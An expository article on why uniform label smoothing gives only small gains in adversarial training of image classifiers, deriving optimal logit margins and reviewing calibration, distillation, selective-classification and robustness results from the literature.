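# Label smoothing in adversarial training: why uniform soft targets can fail to improve robustness to strong perturbations

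## What are label smoothing and adversarial training?

Label smoothing trains a neural-network classifier on targets that give a little probability to every other class, instead of putting all of it on the labelled class. Adversarial training defends a classifier against adversarial examples by training it on them. These are inputs with changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them, chosen to make the classifier go wrong. Many researchers combine the two techniques, but the combination helps less than label smoothing's record elsewhere would suggest.

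### From scores to a smoothed target

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$, say an image, into $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit margin between the correct class and another class is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit.

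Training uses the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, to compare $p$ with a target distribution $q$. The usual target is one-hot, with 1 for the labelled class $y$ and 0 for the rest. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - q_k$. With a one-hot target, the derivative for the labelled class is $p_y - 1$, which is negative for any finite logits. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the correct logit and lowering the others long after the network classifies the example correctly.

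Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, saw two dangers in this. A network that learns to give full probability to every training label may not generalise, and very large gaps between logits make it slow to adapt. Their remedy was to mix the one-hot target with the uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

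Here $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing factor. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, an example whose label is the third class gets the target

$$(0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.91,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01).$$

The wrong classes together get a probability of 0.09, a little less than $\alpha$, because the labelled class also gets a share of the uniform part. This total, $\alpha(K-1)/K$, is the smoothing strength. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the same formula. However, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use a factor for the probability that stays on the label, so their 0.9 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.1.

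Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the smoothed loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and $p$. The added term becomes very large if any class's probability approaches zero, which limits the logit margins. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and cut the error by about 0.2 percentage points. *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) lists later successes in speech recognition and machine translation. It also cites the finding of Müller, Kornblith and Hinton that smoothing improves calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

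The formula uses only the input's label. A blurred image of a cat therefore gets the same target as a sharp one, and "dog" and "truck" each get 0.01 in both. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, accept that smoothing helps ordinary generalisation but argue that treating all the wrong classes equally destroys the relationships between classes.

### Training against an attack

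An attack needs a rule about what it may change. The most common one allows every pixel value to move by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 is eight levels up or down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With the target written as $q$, it reads

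$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, q\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta$ for the network and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training: find weights for which even that worst change does little harm.

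Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), q)\big)$$

The attack first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. It keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every value by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit. For example, with a budget of eight levels, a pixel that was 120 in the original image can range from 112 to 128. If it is now at 127 and its derivative is positive, a step of two levels moves it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

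Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps of two pixel levels each for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies that update when the inner maximum is found exactly and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

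The target $q$ enters this procedure twice. In the outer loss it determines what the weights move towards. In the inner maximisation it determines which perturbation the attack finds, since by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

With a one-hot target, every wrong class has the positive coefficient $p_k$, so the attack pushes the wrong logits up and the correct one down. If the attack uses the smoothed target from above instead, the coefficient of a wrong class becomes $p_k - 0.01$. This is negative for any wrong class with a probability below 0.01, so the attack pushes that class's logit down. If the probability of the correct class is above 0.91, its coefficient also changes sign, and a step that raises the smoothed loss can make the classification more secure.

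It matters where a researcher uses the soft target, and practice differs. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, replace the one-hot target in both the attack and the outer loss. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, state that their PGD attack uses the ground-truth labels, which seems to confine smoothing to the outer loss. Two experiments on "adversarial training with soft labels" may therefore have trained on different perturbations.

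### How researchers measure robustness

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

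PGD can be weak in this sense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

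Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which stays the same when a model multiplies all its logits by a constant. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but works differently from PGD, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack to rank models, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via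 Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

These methods are usually tested on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In this setting, Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with one-hot targets. Its standard accuracy was 82.5%, and its robust accuracy was 53.6% under ten-step PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack.

Robust generalisation is the extent to which robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. It is often poor, and it tends to get worse as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network for 200 passes over CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the robust loss on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting.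 Extra passes rarely do this much harm in ordinary training. They found the effect on four image datasets and with several training methods. The drop was far larger on ImageNet, from 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

Stopping training early and keeping the best version of the network was alone enough to match the gains of nearly every adversarial training algorithm published since the original PGD version. This complicates any claim about label smoothing, because smoothing might raise peak robustness or might only reduce the decline after the peak. The second effect is much less useful to someone who already stops early.

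### Three meanings of "strong perturbation"

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Soften to Defend* that combining label smoothing directly with adversarial training cannot guarantee reliable robustness, "especially in the cases of strong perturbations". They do not specify there what "strong" means, and it could mean any of three things.

With a larger training budget, the network learns from inputs that the attack has moved further. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 levels and tracked accuracy on the 10,000 training images that networks most often got wrong. After the learning-rate cut, accuracy on those hard images rose while test accuracy fell, and both changes were sharper at larger budgets. Lee and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, meaning that the network fits the labels of hard images without learning anything that transfers.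 This gives a reason to expect problems with targets to grow with the training budget, but it doesn't measure the effect of label smoothing.

A perturbation can also be strong because the attacker has a larger budget at test time than in training. Mądry and colleagues tested their trained networks across a range of budgets. Accuracy held or improved at or below the training budget, but for their handwritten-digit network it dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded the training value. They trained these networks with one-hot targets, so the results show how far robustness extends in general, but not whether label smoothing would increase or reduce that range.

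A stronger attack may instead be better at finding harmful perturbations within the same budget. Increasing PGD from seven steps to twenty lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 45.8%, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. Pang and colleagues compared smoothed and one-hot targets directly, testing several smoothing factors under AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD, but only at a budget of 8/255. Good results in those tests don't show how smoothing would affect training at 16/255. Even if smoothing did badly at a larger test budget, the gain at 8/255 could still be real.

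### Why the small gains are a puzzle

There are good reasons to expect label smoothing to help adversarial training more than it helps ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to overconfident targets. The attack distorts the image, but the one-hot label stays as certain as it was for the clean original. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument and observe that in adversarial training the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights starts growing after the learning-rate cut, as it does in ordinary training when many labels are wrong. This similarity suggests that the labels are at fault, though other causes could produce the same curve. If overconfident targets do cause robust overfitting, label smoothing seems an obvious remedy because it makes the targets less confident.

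Pang and colleagues found that mild smoothing raised robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, but too much smoothing lowered it again. In the same study, a slight change in weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, moved robust accuracy by up to about 7 points. Other kinds of softer targets have done better. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reviews methods that take soft targets from another trained model or from the network's own earlier outputs. These methods raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting, though according to the review, the field still lacks a unified view of how they do so.

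That contrast makes it hard to blame soft targets in general, but two features of uniform smoothing could be at fault. It gives every example the same amount of smoothing, which Lee and colleagues consider inadequate for hard examples. It also spreads that amount evenly over the wrong classes, and Yu and colleagues argue that this introduces a bias, since the true probabilities are unlikely to be even. A method can change either feature without changing the other.

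## What does label smoothing do in ordinary training?

Ordinary training involves no attack, so the effect of the training target is easier to isolate. Most of label smoothing's effects on a classifier, good and bad, come from giving the logit margin a finite best value, which one-hot training lacks.

### The best logit margin

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked this out while studying why smoothed networks seem to resist some attacks. Let $M_i = z_y - z_i$ be the margin between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $i$. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+\sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i})$, and the one-hot loss is the negative logarithm of that. Smoothing adds a term that is linear in the margins:

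$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq y} M_i$$

The first term falls as the margins grow, but by less and less. The second rises at a constant rate. Somewhere the two balance, and the derivative with respect to one margin $M_u$ shows where:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial M_u} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - \frac{e^{-M_u}}{1+\sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - p_u$$

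This is zero when $p_u = \alpha/K$. The same condition holds for every wrong class, so all the margins are equal at the optimum, and the correct class has the remaining probability, $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}.$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.91/0.01, or 91, and the best margin is about 4.5. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the ratio is 0.19/0.09, and the best margin shrinks to about 0.75. At $\alpha = 0$ the derivative is $-p_u$, which is negative for any finite margin, so no finite margin is optimal. The best margin also grows with the number of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives each wrong class a target of 0.0001, and the best margin is about 9.1.

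The derivation treats each example's logits as free variables, but a real network computes them all with shared weights. Fu and colleagues also reported the approximate range of logits in their trained networks. Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, so $K = 10$ is the natural value for comparison.

| Smoothing factor α | Best margin for K = 10 | Measured logit range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
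| 0 | none | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The width of the range is the right quantity to compare with the margin because both are differences between logits. It slightly exceeds the prediction at every $\alpha$ above zero, which is unsurprising because the range covers many examples. For one-hot targets, the width of 20 instead reflects roughly how far the logits had spread when training stopped.

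### Why a bounded margin acts as a regulariser

Suppose a network already classifies every training image correctly. With one-hot targets, multiplying all its logits by a constant larger than 1 still lowers the loss. No prediction changes, but confidence rises on every image, including new ones that the network gets wrong. With smoothed targets, scaling the logits up raises the loss once the margins pass 4.5 in the ten-class example, and the loss on a training image is lowest at a confidence of 0.91.

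Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe the term that label smoothing adds to the loss as a soft version of the very strict constraint that all logits be equal. They relate this term to the average distance between the largest logit and the others, from which it differs by at most a constant. The term applies to every example, whether or not the network was overconfident about it.

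Wrong labels give a more concrete reason to want such a penalty. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, considered a network large enough to fit all its training targets exactly. Suppose each label is right with probability $a$ and the target puts probability $p$ on it. In the two-class case, the expected loss against the correct labels is

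$$-a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = a$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the best target puts 0.9 on the label. A one-hot target makes the loss infinite, because the network is then certain of the wrong class on those 10%. With more classes and evenly spread noise, the answer is still $p=a$. Chen and colleagues mapped the measured test loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 over a grid of noise levels and targets, and the maps look much like the predicted ones. That supports an optimal amount of smoothing where labels are noisy. It doesn't tell anyone what $\alpha$ to use on a clean dataset.

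### Accuracy and calibration

Label smoothing's accuracy gains have been modest, starting with the original ImageNet result of a fraction of a percentage point. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists one much larger gain, for a speech-recognition system whose word error rate fell from 8.9% to 6.7%. In the paper's own experiments with $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet, and fell from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10.

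More recent results are somewhat more favorable to label smoothing. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several networks on ImageNet with and without it. Smoothing raised accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.4% to 76.1% for DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer. The training runs left out two common augmentations that also soften the labels, so the transformer had more to gain from smoothing than it would in a typical training recipe.

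Smoothing improved calibration more clearly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing reduced this error from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-to-German translation. However, temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that divides all the logits of a trained network by one number, did as well or better. It reduced the error of the networks trained on one-hot labels to 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018.

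Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, tuned label smoothing and several other methods on the same validation criterion, then applied temperature scaling to all of them. They compared the results by negative log-likelihood, which penalises both wrong predictions and miscalibrated confidence (lower is better). Before scaling, smoothing did better than one-hot training in two of five image settings. After scaling, it did worse in all five, for example scoring 0.219 against 0.186 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. On the 20 Newsgroups text dataset, smoothing kept its advantage after scaling (0.636 against 0.731). Smoothing and one-hot training were both baselines for a method Horowitz and Gal were testing, so this comparison does not depend on that method.

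The likelihoods are poor partly because the smoothed loss isn't a proper scoring rule. Even with unlimited data, the predictions that minimise it are $(1-\alpha)\eta+\alpha u$ rather than the true class probabilities $\eta$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. A network that is right about certain images 99% of the time should ideally state 99% confidence, but smoothing trains it to state less. Smoothing lowers confidence, so it improves calibration as long as confidence was too high. *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes a variant that can also correct underconfidence.

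Language models show the same dependence. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to leave it overconfident, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports this for every language tested. Huang and colleagues found that smoothing during this tuning lowers calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller in the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They attribute the difference to the small models' limited capacity to become overconfident, because a network with a small hidden layer and a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability as sharply.

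Zhou and colleagues found that label smoothing improved calibration but not accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, which are a harder test than images like those in the training data. The calibration error was 0.158 with smoothing and 0.260 without, while the classification error was 35.9% with smoothing and 35.4% without.

### The loss of class-similarity information

A network's last layer compares an image's internal representation with a learned template for each class. A class's logit is larger when the representation is closer to its template, so equal logits for the wrong classes mean roughly equal distances from their templates. Smoothing therefore pushes every cat image towards the cat template and towards equal distances from the dog and truck templates.

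Müller and colleagues showed this by taking three classes at a time and projecting the representations onto the plane through their templates. The images formed broad clusters with one-hot targets, but tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle with smoothing. The clearest example used toy poodles, miniature poodles and a fish, the tench. Under one-hot training, the poodles spread gradually towards the tench, so a poodle's position indicated how much it resembled a tench. Smoothing almost erased that gradation.

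This information doesn't help a network name the right class, but it matters in distillation, where a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher". Those probabilities contain more than the label only if they show which other classes an image resembles. On MNIST, a teacher trained with one-hot targets had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothed labels had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The smoothed teacher was also trained without dropout, another regulariser, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, students of one-hot teachers beat networks trained directly on smoothed labels, while students of smoothed teachers did no better than those networks and sometimes did worse.

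Müller and colleagues also used 300 training images of aeroplanes and 300 of dogs to estimate how much information the difference between the aeroplane and dog logits carries about which image was the input. The maximum is $\log 600$, enough to identify each image. Late in training, the estimate for the smoothed network was only slightly above $\log 2$, which is enough to tell aeroplanes from dogs and little else.

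Whether label smoothing makes a network a worse teacher depends on how the distillation is done. Zhou and colleagues cite a later result by Chandrasegaran and colleagues in which smoothed teachers helped when distillation used a low temperature. The evidence that smoothing makes a network less useful for other tasks seems stronger. Zhou and colleagues froze ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new linear classifier to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% after one-hot training and 74.6% after smoothing. A measure of the variation within each class was also lower after smoothing, at 0.254 compared with 0.331 on the validation images.

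They trace part of the damage to images that the network gets wrong. The term $(\alpha/K)\sum M_i$ rewards smaller margins even when a margin is already negative, meaning a wrong class is ahead. They call this error amplification. The name is a little strong, because for the class in the lead, $p_u$ is at least $1/K$ and so exceeds $\alpha/K$. The full loss therefore still pushes the margin in the right direction, only more weakly than it would without smoothing. Their accuracy figures fit this milder reading. On DeiT-Small, the part of the penalty responsible for error amplification lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.6% when used alone. But removing it from ordinary smoothing raised accuracy only from 75.91% to 75.98%, well within the variation between runs.

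MaxSup, a proposed fix for label smoothing, penalises the largest logit instead of the correct class's logit. These are the same when the network classifies an example correctly, so MaxSup differs from label smoothing only on examples the network gets wrong. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MaxSup reached 77.7% accuracy, 0.8 points above label smoothing. Its transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.0%, almost as high as with one-hot training.

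### Knowing when it is wrong

In selective classification, a network accepts its most confident predictions and rejects the rest. A medical classifier, for example, can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Only the ranking of confidences matters for this task, so a network can be well calibrated on average and still perform poorly.

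In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and one on street scenes from Cityscapes, changing only $\alpha$ between runs. Smoothing made selective classification worse in each case, and more smoothing made it even worse. With risk limited to 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could accept almost no inputs.

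This is odd at first sight, because $(1-\alpha)\eta+\alpha u$ shrinks all confidences without changing their order. A network that fitted this target perfectly would rank its predictions just as well as before. Real networks fit some images much better than others, and the explanation of Xia and colleagues rests on that. They subtract the one-hot gradient from the smoothed one to see what smoothing adds. For the largest logit, the difference is

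$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. Take $\alpha = 0.1$, ten classes and two predictions with the same stated confidence. If one has a 5% chance of being wrong, the push is 0.085. If the other has a 60% chance, it is 0.03. Smoothing takes more confidence away from the prediction that deserved it.

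As expected, the effect was worst on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted only the most confident tenth of predictions, about 9,100 images. Among these, the ResNet-50 trained on one-hot labels made 168 errors, compared with 470 for smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 905 for $\alpha = 0.3$. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

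The remedy they recommend needs no retraining. It centres the logits, divides them by their overall size (a $p$-norm, with $p$ chosen on validation data) and uses the largest result as the confidence score. In a smoothed network, wrong predictions tend to have a higher largest logit than right ones with the same softmax confidence, and the division specifically lowers the scores of those wrong predictions. This recovers much of the lost performance, but it changes little in networks trained on one-hot labels, where the largest logit has no such pattern.

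### Which effects come from uniformity

The derivation of the best margin works for any soft target. If the target assigns probability $q_y$ to the label and $q_k$ to a wrong class, the best margin between them is $\ln(q_y/q_k)$. Suppose the target assigns 0.91 to the label "cat", 0.05 to "dog" and 0.005 to each of the other eight classes. The best margins are then finite, at 2.9 for "dog" and 5.2 for the rest, and the best confidence is still 0.91. Softening the target is therefore enough to bound the margins and lower the confidence, and spreading the remaining probability uniformly also makes the margins equal.

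*probly* (2026) describes label relaxation, which limits only the total probability of the wrong classes. Any prediction under that limit incurs no loss, however the network divides the probability among those classes.

Label Smoothing++, the method of Chhabra and colleagues, instead learns how to divide $\alpha$ among the wrong classes. The true label keeps $1-\alpha$, and each class $y$ has a vector $C_y$, initially uniform, that sets the division. Training $C_y$ with the ordinary cross-entropy would fail, because that loss is lowest when all of $\alpha$ goes to a single wrong class. The method therefore uses the ordinary loss, with the target held fixed, to update the network. A second loss, with target and prediction swapped, updates only $C_y$ and moves it towards the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the learned vector for "dog" gave extra weight to "cat".

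The learned version has the highest reported accuracy throughout, but the largest gaps should be treated with caution. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 75.9% with one-hot targets, 77.3% with uniform smoothing and 79.3% with Label Smoothing++. Chhabra and colleagues appear to have taken the first two figures from other papers. In their own ablation, a version whose $C_y$ had collapsed onto few classes still reached 79.0%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the training set-up. Where they ran all the methods themselves, the gains over uniform smoothing were smaller. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.6% to 85.1% with a ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

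In their pictures of the representations, uniform smoothing placed all the class clusters at equal distances, while Label Smoothing++ kept distances similar to those of one-hot training. Both methods produced compact clusters. Compactness therefore seems to come from giving every image of a class the same target, and equal spacing from making that target uniform. Because Label Smoothing++ learns one vector per class, it can capture that cats generally resemble dogs, but not how much a particular cat does.

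MaxSup keeps the uniform distribution and still avoids nearly all the loss in transfer accuracy, so uniformity alone can't explain that loss. The harm to selective classification also seems to come mostly from softness, because the factor $\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})$ stays in the gradient however a fixed target divides the remaining probability. This follows from the formula of Xia and colleagues, but their experiments used uniform smoothing.

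Chen and colleagues show that when labels are noisy, the best target for a clean test set gives each wrong class a probability equal to the rate at which labellers mistake the correct class for it. The uniform target is optimal only if these rates are all equal.

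## What error does a uniform target make when wrong classes are not equally likely?

A uniform target can give the wrong classes too much or too little probability in total, and it can split that total among them in the wrong proportions. The total error is exactly the sum of these two errors, so we can calculate each one and see which a better smoothing factor would remove.

### An error of amount and an error of division

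Take an image whose label is its most probable class. Let $\eta$ again be the true class probabilities, meaning the fraction of labels each class would receive over a very large number of images just like this one. So far $q$ has meant the whole target, but from here on it is the total true probability of the wrong classes. Let $r_k$ be wrong class $k$'s share of that total, so the class has true probability $q r_k$. The smoothed target $t$ gives $1-s$ to the label and $s/(K-1)$ to each wrong class, where $s$ is the smoothing strength.

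The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the target is from the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,t)=\sum_k \eta_k \ln\frac{\eta_k}{t_k}$$

This is how much a network's expected cross-entropy exceeds the lowest achievable value when the network predicts $t$ but the labels follow $\eta$. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

The chain rule for KL divergence applies when an outcome has two stages. The total divergence is the divergence at the first stage plus the average divergence at the second. Here the first stage settles whether the class is the labelled one. If it isn't, which happens with true probability $q$, the second stage settles which wrong class it is. The target is uniform at that second stage, so the divergence there is $\sum_k r_k \ln\big(r_k(K-1)\big)$, or $\ln(K-1)-H(r)$, where $H(r)=-\sum_k r_k\ln r_k$ is the entropy of the division. Therefore

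$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,t)=\underbrace{(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-s}+q\ln\frac{q}{s}}_{\text{error of amount}}+\underbrace{q\,\big(\ln(K-1)-H(r)\big)}_{\text{error of division}}$$

The error of amount is zero when $s=q$. The error of division does not depend on $s$, so adjusting the smoothing factor does not change it, even if each image has its own factor. This error is zero only if the wrong classes are equally likely.

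For example, with four classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the smoothing strength is 0.075 and the target is (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). Suppose the picture shows a cat, and "dog" has three quarters of the wrong-class probability while "truck" and "ship" have an eighth each.

| q | True probabilities | Error of amount | Error of division | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95, 0.0375, 0.00625, 0.00625 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
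| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.145 | 0.555 |

On the clear image, the uniform target gives the wrong classes nearly the right total probability. The error is small, and more than three quarters of it comes from how that probability is divided among them. On the ambiguous image, the total is badly wrong and causes most of the error, but the error from the division is also eight times as large, because it is proportional to $q$. Both errors can therefore grow if a perturbation makes an image more ambiguous.

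Raising $s$ to 0.4 on the ambiguous image removes the 0.410 and leaves the 0.145. The true probabilities correspond to a logit margin of $\ln(0.6/0.3)$, about 0.7, between "cat" and "dog", and about 2.5 between "cat" and "truck". Under the corrected uniform target, the best margin is 1.5 against every wrong class, so the network should end up too confident that the image isn't a dog and not confident enough that it isn't a truck.

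*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2022) derived the same split for a student network that learns from a teacher's probabilities, and tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-100. The two-way part matches only the teacher's confidence in the labelled class, and the wrong-class part matches how the teacher divides probability among the other classes. A small ResNet reached 72.5% accuracy with one-hot labels alone. Adding the two-way part lowered this to 68.6%, while adding the wrong-class part raised it to 74.3%, more than the 73.6% from adding both. This comparison slightly favours the wrong-class part, which had full weight when used alone but was weighted by the teacher's total wrong-class probability in the combined loss. The two-way part was more useful on harder data, where adding it to the wrong-class part made no difference with 10% random labels but gained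 0.6 points with 30%.

### Why the decisions need not change

A strong objection to these concerns is that uniform smoothing distorts the probabilities but changes no decisions, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target everywhere. Over many similar images, the smoothed targets average to $(1-\alpha)\eta+\alpha u$, where $u$ is again the uniform distribution. As noted for selective classification, this average keeps the classes in their original order, so the most probable class stays the most probable for every $\alpha$ below 1.

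*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) proves this for smoothing strengths $s<(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, the wrong classes could together have almost 90% of the target before the best decision changed.

Averaging also removes most of the error in the ambiguous image's probabilities. Its average target is (0.565, 0.295, 0.07, 0.07), which gives "dog" a much higher probability than "truck". Its divergence from the true probabilities is 0.007 nats, compared with 0.555 for a network that fits the single target exactly. Uniform smoothing is thus a much smaller problem for a network that pools the labels of similar images than for one that learns each image's target separately.

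In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled copies of MNIST digits for every correctly labelled one, which on average equals smoothing with $\alpha$ at about 0.99. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. They also trained a smaller network directly on the average loss, without any random labels, and its accuracy did not fall as they increased the simulated noise. They attribute this to uniform noise shrinking the gradient without changing its direction. That is exact only while the predictions are close to uniform, because otherwise the smoothing term has a gradient of its own.

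Rolnick and colleagues also tested label noise that favoured particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

### How a wrong probability becomes a wrong decision

The objection assumes unlimited data, but CIFAR-10 contains each photograph once, with one label. A network can learn that a certain kind of cat picture has a 30% chance of being a dog only by pooling the labels of similar pictures. If it fits each target separately, it can't learn this, because a uniform target gives "dog" the same probability as every other wrong class.

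A shortage of data does not make smoothing harmful by itself. If a classifier only counted the labels of neighbouring images, smoothing would never change the predicted class, because it shrinks real and accidental differences in the counts by the same factor. Smoothing can do harm only if something that does not shrink with these differences also affects the prediction, such as weight decay or irrelevant input features that the network has fitted.

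Li and colleagues found that label smoothing can increase test error even when it leaves the best possible decisions unchanged. They generated a two-class problem with 128 features, only two of them informative, and trained a small network on 12,000 examples. The test error was 24.8% without smoothing, 24.6% at a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 25.7% at 0.3. With only one wrong class, smoothing cannot misdivide probability among wrong classes, so the extra mistakes must come from the total amount of probability it assigns to the wrong class.

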